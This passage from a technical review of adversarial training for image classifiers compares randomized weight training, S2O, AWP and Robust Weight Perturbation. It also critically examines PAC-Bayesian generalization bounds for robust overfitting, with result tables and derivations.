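On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, the method raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.0% for TRADES to 54.2%, and natural accuracy from 84.65% to 85.98%. Most of the robustness gain came from the first-derivative term, since the method reached 54.0% without the second-derivative term. On a PreAct ResNet-18, AutoAttack robustness was sensitive to η, at 49.7% for η = 0.1, 50.3% for 0.2 and 48.9% for 0.3. The paper's text gives 50.8% for the setting its table lists at 50.3%, so differences of half a point deserve little weight.

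Computing derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights takes a lot of time and memory. An epoch on WideResNet-34-10 took 2,362 seconds, compared with 1,666 for TRADES, and GPU memory use rose from 12.9 to 26.4 gigabytes. With only the first-derivative term, an epoch took 2,161 seconds.

### Second-order statistics of the weights

The other approach, Second-Order Statistics Optimization (S2O), also treats the weights as random but adds no noise during training. *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2022) derives it from a PAC-Bayesian bound, a guarantee on test loss for weights drawn from a distribution around the trained ones. Earlier PAC-Bayesian bounds assumed independent Gaussian noise on every weight. S2O allows the noise on the weights of one layer to be correlated, with correlation matrix R. The bound is then tighter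 when the determinant of R is larger and when the largest eigenvalues of the row and column correlation matrices are smaller.

Both quantities take a lot of computation to optimize during training, so Jin and colleagues reduce the sum of the squared entries of R instead. A case with two weights shows why this is reasonable. If their correlation is 0, the determinant is 1, the largest eigenvalue is 1 and the sum of squares is 2. If it is 0.5, these become 0.75, 1.5 and 2.5, so lowering the sum of squares raises the determinant and lowers the largest eigenvalue. They prove this relationship for matrices whose correlations are all equal and check more general cases by simulation.

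The next step is to estimate R. A Laplace approximation treats the trained weights as the peak of a Gaussian distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the Hessian. For one layer, the Hessian is roughly a product of two smaller matrices, one built from the activations entering the layer and the other from the loss. S2O keeps only the activation part. With M as the average of aaᵀ over the images, where a is the vector of activations, the penalty is

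$$\alpha\big(\|A_x\|_F^2+\|A_{x'}\|_F^2\big),\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{(M^{-1})_{ij}}{\sqrt{(M^{-1})_{ii}\,(M^{-1})_{jj}}}$$

One term uses natural images and the other uses attacked ones, and ‖·‖²_F is the sum of squared entries. Apart from their sign, the off-diagonal entries of A are partial correlations, which measure how strongly two activations vary together when the others are held fixed. So S2O in effect discourages features that duplicate one another. To save time, the experiments apply the penalty only at the last layer.

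The derivation departs a long way from the bound. It replaces two quantities with a third, drops half of the Hessian approximation and ignores all layers but one. The bound also lets the prover choose the noise distribution, and independent noise already gives the largest possible determinant and the smallest eigenvalues. The correlations are tied to the network only through the Laplace approximation. The theory therefore motivates the penalty but doesn't show that it improves generalization.

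The penalty does improve plain adversarial training on a PreAct ResNet-18, but only within a narrow range of α.

| α | Natural accuracy | Training robustness, PGD-20 | Test robustness, PGD-20 | Test robustness, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.41 | 62.33 | 52.77 | 47.1 |
| 0.05 | 83.22 | 61.99 | 53.82 | 48.5 |
| 0.1 | 83.65 | 61.50 | 55.11 | 48.3 |
| 0.3 | 82.89 | 59.36 | 54.24 | 46.5 |

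At α = 0.1, the gap between training and test robustness under PGD-20 falls from 9.6 to 6.4 points. About 2.3 points come from better test robustness and 0.8 from lower training robustness. Under AutoAttack, the gain in test robustness is about half as large. At α = 0.3, the gap narrows further, to 5.1 points, but AutoAttack robustness is lower than without the penalty. S2O lengthens an epoch by about 20%.

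The revised version, *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026), is based on a tighter bound. The earlier bound contained a factor that depended on the type of attack and grew with its strength. In the new bound, the limit on attack size, ε, enters only by increasing the maximum input size. The new bound covers ℓ2 attacks, although most of the experiments use ℓ∞.

The revision also tests S2O in more settings, and the gains vary. Combining it with a method that aims to preserve natural accuracy raised AutoAttack robustness on CIFAR-10 from 50.77% to 53.16%, while natural accuracy fell by 0.4 points. On two vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet, the gains were 0.6 and 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, and 2.2 and 3.4 points on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Every Imagenette score is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that the test used only 500 images. With that many images, each score has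 a sampling error of about two points. For a network that already trains on a million generated images, the gain on CIFAR-10 was 0.4 points.

### Do these methods add to AWP?

Both groups of experiments include networks trained with AWP. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and all training uses the TRADES loss. Randomized training in the table uses both derivative terms.

| Method and setting | TRADES | TRADES + method | TRADES + AWP | TRADES + AWP + method |
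|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized training, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 |
| Randomized training, CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 28.6 | 30.2 |
| S2O, CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 48.6 | 49.5 | 51.7 | 52.4 |
| S2O, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 52.7 | 54.1 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| S2O, CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 28.5 | 29.9 |

AWP alone is more robust than either of the other methods alone in every row, by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Adding one of those methods to AWP raises robustness by 0.7 to 1.6 points in four rows and lowers it by 0.3 in the remaining row. That loss is within the spread of repeated runs, so S2O probably added nothing to AWP on the wide network for CIFAR-10, although the same network gained 1.45 points under PGD-20. The 2026 revision repeats these S2O scores unchanged, so it is not a second measurement.

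Randomized training adds as much to AWP on CIFAR-10 as it does to TRADES, 1.2 points in each case. If it worked only by flattening the loss, as AWP does, it should add less to a network that AWP had already flattened. A plausible explanation is that its terms also make the network treat natural and altered images more consistently. On CIFAR-100, adding randomized training to AWP raises natural accuracy from 60.38% to 64.71%, much more than it raises robustness. S2O raises natural accuracy by a similar amount, from 60.27% to 64.17%.

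Results on other networks are less encouraging. With AWP, randomized training adds 0.2 points of accuracy under AutoAttack on VGG16, an older convolutional network, and 1.7 on MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices. Under the ℓ2 bound, a PreAct ResNet-18 gains 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.6 on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on SVHN.

All of these comparisons come from overlapping teams that developed the methods, and none includes a version of AWP with plain noise added using the same extra computation. The gains may also depend partly on the baseline. The TRADES network in the randomized-training comparison has a natural accuracy of 84.65% and an AutoAttack score of 53.0%, the same figures as in Wu and colleagues' paper, so it may be the same public model rather than one trained under identical conditions.

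### Networks that must tolerate noisy weights

Random perturbation is a more natural choice when the weights will be noisy. Analog computing chips store weights as electrical conductances, whose errors act like random shifts in the weights. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, compared random noise and SAM as ways to prepare networks for such errors. Their experiments measure accuracy on natural images when noise disturbs the weights. They do not test attacks on the images, so the results do not show which perturbation makes adversarial training more robust.

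They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and added Gaussian noise to its weights at test time, scaled to the largest weight in each filter. The table gives accuracy for the best training setting at each noise strength σ, averaged over three networks and, for nonzero σ, ten noise draws.

| Noise at test, σ | Ordinary training | Random noise in training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 81.2 |
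| 0.02 | 77.2 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| 0.03 | 72.0 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| 0.05 | 56.2 | 71.0 | 66.5 |
| 0.07 | 47.1 | 61.4 | 53.6 |

SAM is better for weak noise and random perturbation for strong noise. Training with slightly more noise than expected at test time worked better than matching it. The best training σ was 0.06 for a test σ of 0.05, and 0.08, the strongest tested, for a test σ of 0.07.

SAM doesn't improve in the same way when its perturbation grows. Its best radius was 0.2 or 0.3 at every noise level, and a radius of 0.8 reduced accuracy without noise to 72.3%. Jacobson and colleagues attribute this to vanishing gradients. A large worst-case shift quickly pushes the weights into a region where the gradient is tiny, so training stalls before reaching a low loss. Random shifts cause the same problem to a lesser degree because the slope in a random direction is gentler.

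They reduced the stalling by starting the perturbation at zero and increasing it during training. With a quadratic increase, accuracy at a test σ of 0.07 rose from 53.6% to 60.2% for SAM and from 61.4% to 65.3% for random noise. The best final radius for SAM rose from 0.3 to 1.0. The same stalling could explain why AWP hurts training at large γ, and a gradual increase might then allow larger values. They did not test this, since their experiments did not include adversarial training.

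In simulations of two types of memory device, training with SAM gave the highest accuracy when weight errors were small, and training with random noise did when they were large. On SONOS flash, which has small errors, SAM reached 80.3%, ordinary training 79.3% and random noise 79.0%. On RRAM, a resistive memory whose total weight error was about ten times as large, random noise reached 74.0%, SAM 68.4% and ordinary training 65.6%.

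### Which perturbation for which purpose

For robustness to altered images, the worst-case weight perturbation is the better default. Random noise would save only one gradient computation in twelve, and AWP's larger gain in robustness easily justifies the extra computation. Randomized training and S2O are reasonable additions to AWP when a point of robustness or several points of natural accuracy on CIFAR-100 are worth 20% to 40% more training time. Any such gain is worth checking with AutoAttack on the network in question.

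The better perturbation for making a network tolerate weight errors depends on the size of the errors. A SAM-style worst-case shift works better for small errors and also improves accuracy without noise, while random noise works better for large ones. A network that must withstand both attacked images and noisy hardware might need both kinds of perturbation, but neither Wu and colleagues' experiments nor those on noisy weights measured both kinds of robustness together.

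## What do PAC-Bayesian bounds show about it?

PAC-Bayesian bounds are upper limits on a network's average error on new data when random noise disturbs its weights. Wu and colleagues used one in 2020 to justify adversarial weight perturbation theoretically. It fails as a proof, because the limit is about 8,500 for a network of the size they trained, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. Later bounds have sounder proofs but are also too large to guarantee anything. So far, the bounds have mainly been useful for suggesting what researchers should measure during training.

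### The bound

A PAC-Bayesian bound describes a random network instead of a single one. Before training, one chooses a probability distribution P over weights, called the prior, without looking at the training data. After training, one adds random noise u to the trained weights w, and the distribution of w+u is the posterior. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of n training images,

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\rho_{\text{new}}(w+u)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_u\big[\rho(w+u)\big]+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln(2n/\delta)}{n}}$$

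In this formula, ρ is the share of training images that the network misclassifies under the worst permitted alteration, not the average cross-entropy, and ρ_new is the same share for new images. The KL divergence measures how far the posterior is from the prior, and it is larger the more the training data have determined the weights. The square root is the complexity term.

With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the complexity term is 0.07, or seven percentage points of error, when the posterior is identical to the prior. The term reaches 1 when the KL divergence is about 3,100, and beyond that the bound is vacuous, meaning it would hold for any network.

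This theorem also applies when the images are attacked, because it requires only a bounded loss and the worst-case error on an image is still either 0 or 1. Xu and Zhang use the same fact in their proof.

### The 2020 argument

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, the argument follows one that Neyshabur and colleagues made for ordinary training in 2017. It starts by splitting the first term on the right into the error at w and the average rise when noise moves the weights:

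$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\rho(w+u)\big]=\rho(w)+\Big\{\mathbb{E}_u\big[\rho(w+u)\big]-\rho(w)\Big\}$$

The part in braces is the expected sharpness. Wu and colleagues take u to be Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ for every weight, and the prior to be Gaussian with the same σ, centred at zero. They set σ = α‖w‖ for a constant α, so the noise grows in proportion to the norm of the weights. The complexity term then no longer depends on w, which leaves only the training error and the sharpness to minimize. Finally, they replace the average over u with the maximum, which is at least as large. This gives the AWP objective, ρ at the worst nearby weights.

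### Testing the steps

The complexity term does become a constant, but Wu and colleagues print the wrong one. For two Gaussians with the same σ, one centred at w and the other at zero, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\alpha^2\|w\|^2}=\frac{1}{2\alpha^2}$$

They print 1/(2α), which gives 50 for α = 0.01, but the correct value is 5,000. Their first formula also doesn't divide the logarithm by n, which alone would make the complexity term at least 15, but the second formula corrects this.

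The prior is also a problem, because the theorem holds only for a prior chosen without the training data, and a prior with σ = α‖w‖ depends on the norm of the trained weights. This mistake is easy to repair. In *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) solve the same problem in a different proof. They set a grid of possible values in advance, prove the bound for each one, and then use the value nearest to the trained network's. A grid of a thousand values would add only ln 1000, about 7, to the numerator under the square root.

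Replacing the average with a maximum is harder to justify. An average over noise cannot exceed the maximum over every shift the noise can produce, but Gaussian noise has no largest shift, and AWP searches only a small region in which each layer moves by at most γ times its norm. Whether that region covers the noise depends on the length of the noise vector u. In a network with p weights, this length is almost always close to σ√p, or α‖w‖√p. For a PreAct ResNet-18 with about 11.2 million weights, √p is about 3,350, and the length varies by only about 0.02% from one draw to the next. At α = 0.001, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of only 0.1% of the norm of the whole weight vector, yet the noise vector is more than three times as long as the weight vector.

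For the noise to have the same length as an AWP shift with γ = 0.005, α must be 0.005/3,350, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The KL divergence is then about 2.2 × 10¹¹, and the complexity term is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2.2\times10^{11}}{50{,}000}}\approx 8{,}500$$

The table shows what happens with longer noise. The last column uses the KL value that Wu and colleagues print.

| Length of the noise, as a multiple of ‖w‖ | α | Complexity term, correct KL | Complexity term, printed KL |
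|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8,500 | 10.3 |
| 0.01 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4,200 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 42 | 0.73 |
| 42 | 0.013 | 1.0 | 0.13 |

The misprint makes the problem look smaller than it is, but even the printed formula gives bounds of 10.3 and 7.3 at AWP's usual perturbation sizes, far above the largest possible error rate of 1. With the correct KL, the complexity term falls below 1 only when the noise is more than 42 times as long as the weights. A network with that much noise would do no better than chance, and its sharpness would be very large. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, random noise only as long as the weights already ruined the fit to the training images.

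AWP's maximum covers the noise only if α is about a millionth, but the complexity term is reasonably small only if α is about a hundredth. No single α satisfies both conditions, so the bound does not show that the robust generalization gap is at most the sharpness that AWP reduces.

Apart from its numerical problems, the PAC-Bayesian argument does not explain why AWP beats random noise. The bound contains the average rise in error under random weight shifts, so it most directly supports training with random noise. But random noise of the same length as AWP's perturbation barely changes the loss and does not improve robustness. AWP uses the maximum rise instead, which is far more pessimistic than the average. The bound gives no reason to prefer the maximum beyond convenience, which is roughly how Wu and colleagues justify it.

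### What remains as a heuristic

The argument is still somewhat useful for organizing the problem, because it separates two requirements, a good fit to attacked training images and low sensitivity to changes in the weights. This matches the experiments by Wu and colleagues, in which early stopping gave a flat loss but too poor a fit. The argument also gives a reason to scale the perturbation with the weights, because without σ = α‖w‖ a network could lower its complexity term just by shrinking its weights.

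The bound scales its noise more crudely than AWP scales its perturbations, though. The noise has the same standard deviation in every layer, while AWP limits the perturbation of each layer separately. Rescaling neighbouring ReLU layers changes ‖w‖, and therefore the noise and the sharpness, without changing the predictions.

If two networks have the same complexity term, the one with lower training error plus sharpness has the lower bound. But when both bounds are in the thousands, their order is no evidence about which network makes fewer errors. Evidence for a ranking has to come from measurements, and the measured link between flatness and the gap is weak.

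### The bound for SAM

Foret and colleagues proved a closely related bound for SAM, which handles the maximum more carefully. For a maximum shift of length r, and with high probability over the training data,

$$L_{\text{new}}(w)\ \le\ \max_{\|e\|_2\le r}L(w+e)+h\!\left(\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{r^2}\right)$$

where L is the average loss on unaltered training images, L_new is the expected loss on new ones, and h is an increasing function. The penalty λ‖w‖² in the SAM objective stands in for h. In the detailed version of the theorem, h is roughly the square root of p·ln(1+‖w‖²/r²)/n once p is large.

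The proof uses Gaussian noise small enough to stay within the radius r almost always, and adds a small allowance for the cases where it doesn't. It also uses a wider prior than Wu and colleagues do. Their prior has the same standard deviation as the noise, so at γ = 0.005 the trained weights are about 670,000 standard deviations from its centre. The wider prior has a standard deviation close to the typical size of a weight, so the trained weights are not unusual under it, and the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of ‖w‖²/r² instead of in proportion to it.

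This change makes the bound much smaller. With r equal to 0.5% of the weight norm, 11.2 million weights and 50,000 images, h is about 49. A similar prior would cut the complexity term in Wu and colleagues' bound from 8,500 to about 140. Both bounds would still be vacuous, and h would fall below 1 only if the radius were about 15 times the weight norm.

The theorem also assumes that adding the Gaussian noise to w does not lower the expected loss on new data. This assumption lets the bound apply to the network itself instead of to its noisy versions. It is plausible near a minimum of the loss, but nobody can check it exactly for a real network, because it concerns the loss on all possible images.

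The same proof works with the loss on attacked images in place of the ordinary loss, since the attacked loss is bounded too. This would give a correct theorem for an objective like AWP's, but with one radius for the whole network instead of one per layer. The bound would be about as loose, and it would apply to the true maximum over weights and images, which AWP only approximates with one gradient step on the weights and ten PGD steps on the images. The SAM bound also doesn't explain Foret and colleagues' finding that SAM works better when small groups of images get separate weight shifts, because the maximum in the theorem uses one shift for the entire training set.

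### Bounds from the size of the weights

Another kind of bound uses random noise only in the proof and applies to the trained network itself. If noise hardly changes a network's scores, a bound on the noisy network's error also limits its error without noise. The proof then requires knowing how much noise the network can tolerate, which depends on the size of its weights.

The result that Xiao and colleagues prove uses a margin, the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the best score of any other class. Let R₀ be the probability that the worst permitted attack fools the network on a new image. Let R̂_τ be the share of training images on which the worst attack can bring the margin down to τ or less. Then, for a ReLU network with d layers of at most h units each and inputs of length at most B,

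$$R_0-\widehat R_\tau\ \le\ O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2\,d^2h\ln(dh)\,\Phi+\ln(dn/\delta)}{\tau^2 n}}\right),\qquad \Phi=(s_1s_2\cdots s_d)^2\left(\frac{F_1^2}{s_1^2}+\cdots+\frac{F_d^2}{s_d^2}\right)$$

Here s_i is the spectral norm of layer i, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and F_i is the layer's norm as AWP measures it. Φ is the spectral complexity, and the product in it is an upper bound on how much the network can amplify a small change passing through its layers. Dividing one ReLU layer's weights by 10 and multiplying the next layer's by 10 leaves Φ unchanged, which is an advantage over the bound in the AWP paper.

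Earlier PAC-Bayesian proofs for attacked images needed an extra assumption. When the weights change, the worst attack on each image changes too, so the proof has to compare two networks on two different inputs. Farnia, Zhang and Tse handled this in 2018 by assuming that the slope of the loss with respect to the image never falls below some value κ near the data. Their bound goes to infinity as κ approaches zero, and it is hard to verify that κ is not tiny.

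Xiao and colleagues avoid the assumption by comparing margins instead of outputs. When the weights change, the worst-case margin never changes by more than the largest change in margin on a single altered version of the input. For example, suppose an attacker can choose between two altered versions of an image, with margins of 0.8 and 0.5 under one set of weights and 0.4 and 0.6 under slightly different weights. The attacker picks the second version in the first case and the first version in the second, so the worst-case margin drops from 0.5 to 0.4. This is a change of 0.1, while the margins on the two versions change by 0.4 and 0.1.

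Suppose one network has a higher worst-case margin than another. On the image where the second network's margin is lowest, the first network's margin is at least as high as its own minimum. The two margins therefore differ on that image by at least as much as the worst-case margins do. So a limit on how much noise can move the margin on any fixed input also applies to the worst-case margin. The only change is that B becomes B+ε, because attacked inputs may be slightly longer.

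For ε = 0, the theorem reduces to the standard bound for ordinary training, which Neyshabur and colleagues proved in 2017. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the extra terms in earlier robust bounds came from the proofs and do not explain why robustness generalizes so poorly. For an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on images with colour values between 0 and 1, the factor containing ε grows by only about 3%. They measured the gaps and evaluated both bounds for VGG-19 networks:

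| | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap after ordinary training, points | 1.13 | 9.21 | 23.61 |
| Standard bound | 1.3 × 10⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 3.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Gap after adversarial training, points | 9.67 | 51.41 | 78.82 |
| Robust bound | 3.2 × 10⁴ | 6.0 × 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹³ |

On CIFAR-10, the robust bound is about 45 times the standard one. Almost none of that difference can come directly from ε, so nearly all of it must come from the spectral complexity and the margins. Xiao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training's larger spectral complexity is a likely reason for its larger generalization gap. The bound and the gap both increase in every column, but not in proportion. On MNIST, the gap grows 8.6-fold and the bound 2.4-fold, while on CIFAR-100 the gap grows 3.3-fold and the bound 49-fold. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the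 bounds is the main limitation of their result.

The theorem has no flatness term that AWP would reduce directly, and the experiments do not include AWP. The one indirect connection is through the size of the weights. Wu and colleagues found that AWP makes the weights in the deeper layers of a PreAct ResNet-18 smaller and more symmetrically distributed, and leaves the shallower layers about the same. Smaller weights could mean lower spectral complexity. But this network has batch normalization, which cancels the scale of the weights, and the theorem covers only ReLU networks without it, plus a simple residual version. So smaller weights alone are little evidence that the AWP network is less complex in the relevant sense.

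### Following the weights during training

All of these bounds describe the end of training, but robust overfitting develops over time. In 2026, Xu and Zhang proposed a bound that changes from step to step. They do not pick the noise for convenience. Their posterior is the distribution of weights that training itself produces, because different random batches would have led to slightly different weights. They model momentum SGD as

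$$z_{t+1}=\kappa z_t+\nabla\rho(w_t)+\xi_t,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta z_{t+1}$$

where ρ is again the average adversarial loss, z is the accumulated update, κ is the momentum, η is the learning rate and ξ is the gradient noise, the difference between the gradient on a batch and on the whole training set.

Near a reference point w̃, they approximate the loss by a quadratic with gradient g and Hessian H. If the posterior at some step is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the prior is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ_P², the limit on the expected adversarial loss is

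$$\rho(\tilde w)+\underbrace{g^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big[\frac{\|\mu\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{\sigma_P^2}-\ln\det\Sigma\Big]}_{\text{distance from the prior}}+\text{remaining terms}$$

with Δ = μ − w̃. The number β, usually of the order of √n, balances the terms. The remaining terms are constants and the error of the quadratic approximation.

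The bias is the change in loss from the reference point to the average weights. If training has settled, the average weights are at w̃ − H⁻¹g, the minimum of the quadratic, and the bias is negative. The variance term is the loss added by random variation of the weights around their average. If the loss has a curvature of 10 in some direction and the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 there, this variation adds ½ × 10 × 0.01 = 0.05. The last group contains the KL divergence, whose −ln det Σ term grows as the variation shrinks, because a narrow posterior is further from a broad prior.

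The amount of jitter depends on three things. Let λ be the curvature in one direction, an eigenvalue of H, and let c be the variance of the gradient noise in the same direction. Once training has settled, the variance of the weights in that direction is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{\eta}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{c}{\lambda\left(2-\frac{\eta\lambda}{1+\kappa}\right)}$$

The formula holds only while ηλ stays below 2(1+κ). This curvature limit keeps the weights out of narrow valleys when the learning rate is high. For the period just after the learning rate is cut, before training settles, Xu and Zhang assume that the curvature and noise stay constant over short windows. They update the covariance at each step by shrinking the old covariance and adding new noise.

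With momentum 0.9, a direction with λ = 10 and c = 1 adds 0.34 to the bound through the variance term at a learning rate of 0.1. After the rate is cut to 0.01, it adds only 0.026, because smaller steps make the weights fluctuate less. This drop fits the jump in robust test accuracy just after the first cut, which flatness alone does not explain. In Xu and Zhang's account, training then moves the network into sharper regions over the following epochs as it lowers the training loss. Curvature and noise grow, the variance term rises again, and test robustness declines.

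### Curvature and noise in three kinds of training

To test this account, Xu and Zhang trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, adversarial training and AWP, using the standard 200-epoch schedule and γ = 0.01 for AWP. At each epoch they estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian by power iteration, with 30 iterations per eigenvalue and 128 batches. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until it lines up with the direction of greatest curvature, without needing the whole matrix. They also measured how much the batch gradients varied along each of the 20 directions. The estimates took about 155 GPU-hours, more than twice as long as the training.

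| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs 100 to 150 | Curvature and noise rise | Curvature rises about fourfold, noise about twofold | Growth much weaker |
| After epoch 150 | Both fall almost to zero | Curvature stays high and keeps rising | Growth still held down |
| Variance term | Keeps falling | Falls at each cut, then climbs | Stays under control |
| Bias terms | Approach zero | Level, with occasional spikes | Gradually diverge |

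One likely reason for the collapse in ordinary training is that the curvature of cross-entropy depends on the network's confidence. For two classes, its second derivative with respect to the score is q(1−q), where q is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so it falls from 0.25 at q = 0.5 to about 0.01 at q = 0.99. An ordinary network becomes confident on nearly every training image, while an adversarially trained one still fails on many attacked images.

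AWP clearly keeps the largest eigenvalues low, which agrees with Stutz and colleagues' single measurement at the end of training. Rescaling can change an eigenvalue without changing any prediction, but it probably does not explain the low eigenvalues here. Where batch normalization follows a layer, smaller weights mean higher curvature. If Xu and Zhang's AWP network also had smaller weights in its deeper layers, rescaling would have raised its eigenvalues.

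The evidence that curvature drives the decline in test robustness is weaker. In the settled state, the variance term is half of λσ², and multiplying the formula above by λ cancels most of the dependence on curvature:

$$\lambda\sigma^2=\frac{\eta}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{c}{2-\frac{\eta\lambda}{1+\kappa}}$$

In the direction with curvature λ = 10 and noise c = 1, at a learning rate of 0.01, the variance term grows by a factor of 2.2 if curvature grows fourfold and noise twofold, as in the measurements. The noise accounts for a factor of 2 and the curvature for only 1.09. Curvature matters much more near the limit of 380. If λ grew from 80 to 320, it alone would multiply the term by 5. So whether the rise comes mainly from higher curvature or from noisier gradients depends on how close the network is to its limit. AWP reduces both quantities, so its effect on the variance term doesn't show which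 one is the main cause.

### The assumptions

Xu and Zhang argue that after a learning-rate cut, the fall in variance outweighs the rise in −ln det Σ. This holds in the sharpest directions but remains open for the whole bound, because they track only 20 of about 11 million directions. Sharp directions add most to the variance term, but every direction contributes to −ln det Σ. With β = √50,000 ≈ 224, a tenfold contraction in one direction adds about 0.005 to this logarithmic term, which comes to 0.1 over 20 directions but would be about 58,000 over all of them. Flat directions contract slowly, so the true figure is smaller, but a tenfold contraction in just 1% of them would add several hundred.

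Xu and Zhang also don't compute the bound's total value. They leave out the constants and the training loss and track how the other terms change over time. The full bound is probably as vacuous as the others. That matters less for tracking changes, but it means their evidence consists of curves that rise and fall together, as in the earlier flatness studies.

The formulas also make the simplifying assumptions that the curvature is positive in every direction and that the gradient noise has the same principal directions as the Hessian. Xu and Zhang checked the second assumption and found that the leading directions largely align. They infer the jitter of the weights from the formula, but could test it more directly by restarting training from one checkpoint with different batch orders and measuring how far the resulting weights spread.

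The model describes an update that uses the gradient at the current weights, but AWP uses the gradient at shifted weights. The jitter in AWP may not follow the same formula, so the variance estimates for AWP are less reliable than those for plain adversarial training.

### Does AWP flatten too much?

Xu and Zhang also conclude that AWP may penalize curvature too strongly and underfit the training data. They point to its high adversarial loss on training images and to the bias terms, which drift over time instead of staying level. Their theoretical reason is that a robust network cannot be flat in every direction. For a small ℓ2 attack, the adversarial loss is roughly

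$$\rho(w)\approx L(w)+\frac{\epsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla_x\ell(f_w(x_i),y_i)\big\|_2$$

so a network needs both a low loss on natural images and a loss that changes little when the image changes. Differentiating this expression twice with respect to the weights gives the curvature of the natural loss plus an extra term that is never negative. The extra term is large when a small change in the weights strongly alters the network's sensitivity to its input. Xu and Zhang argue that it grows as training aligns these sensitivities across images, so that low adversarial loss requires a few sharp directions. A method that flattens all of them would then also hold back useful learning.

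Using this proposition to explain their measurements has two problems. The extra term exists because the worst attack changes when the weights change, but their Hessian estimates hold the attacked images fixed, so the term cannot account for the high curvature they measured. The experiments also use an ℓ∞ bound. In their formula for that case, the extra term includes only pixels where the gradient of the loss is exactly zero, and such pixels should be rare.

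The bias terms are also ambiguous evidence of underfitting. AWP minimizes the shifted loss ρ(w+v), and the gradient of ρ at w need not be zero at the weights it finds, so a bias that does not settle could be a normal result of the method. The high training loss is more direct evidence, though a small part of it may come from the evaluation, since Xu and Zhang measured robustness with 20 attack steps for AWP and 10 for plain adversarial training.

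A poorer fit does not by itself mean that AWP is too strong, since some of the fit it prevents would not have carried over to new images. Xu and Zhang trained AWP at only one perturbation size and did not test whether a weaker or more targeted penalty would do better. For future work, they propose a selective version that would restrain curvature in general but relax the penalty in the directions that carry robust features. To test it, researchers would need to identify those directions during training and then show higher robust accuracy on test images as well as a lower training loss.

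## What do later variants change, and what do they add?

AWP already prevents nearly all of the drop in test robustness late in training on CIFAR-10, which leaves later methods only peak robustness and the natural accuracy that small networks lose to improve there. Most still perturb both images and weights, but they change which images determine the weight perturbation, which layers are perturbed, or when weight perturbation begins. One variant appears to beat AWP by more than four points under PGD, but the gains are roughly one point in the better-controlled comparisons under AutoAttack.

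### Computing the shift from low-loss images

AWP computes its shift from the average loss of the batch, so the images with the largest gradients influence it most. With two classes, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is 1 − q, where q is the probability of the correct class. An image at q = 0.1 therefore has nine times as much influence on the shift as one at q = 0.9. As a result, the shift mainly disturbs the fit to images the network already gets wrong.

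*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* tests which attacked training images should be used to compute the weight shift. Its experiments, run with a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, sort the images by loss and compute the shift from one loss range at a time. Shifts computed from low-loss images were enough to stop robust overfitting, while those from high-loss images did not stop it and also lowered test robustness.

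The method that follows, Robust Weight Perturbation, uses only images whose loss is at most a threshold c_min:

$$v\leftarrow v+\nabla_v\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\ell(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i)\le c_{\min}\big]\;\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i\big)$$

The indicator 𝟙 is 1 for images under the threshold and 0 for the rest. For each batch, the procedure is:

1. Attack the images with PGD-10, as usual.
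2. Find the altered images whose loss at w+v is at most c_min. If there are none, stop changing v.
3. Take the gradient step above and rescale v to length γ‖w‖.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to ten times.
5. Update w with the gradient at w+v over all the images in the batch, including those above the threshold.

A threshold of zero gives plain adversarial training, and an infinite threshold gives AWP. The best value on CIFAR-10 was 1.7, which corresponds to a probability of 18% for the correct class, so "low loss" images can include misclassified ones. On CIFAR-100 the threshold is 4.0, or a probability of 1.8%, compared with 1% for random guessing. This threshold probably excludes few images, so the method should behave much like AWP there. The results are consistent with this. The method's best checkpoint withstands PGD-20 on 31.17% of test images, against 30.89% for AWP, a difference within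 the spread of repeated runs.

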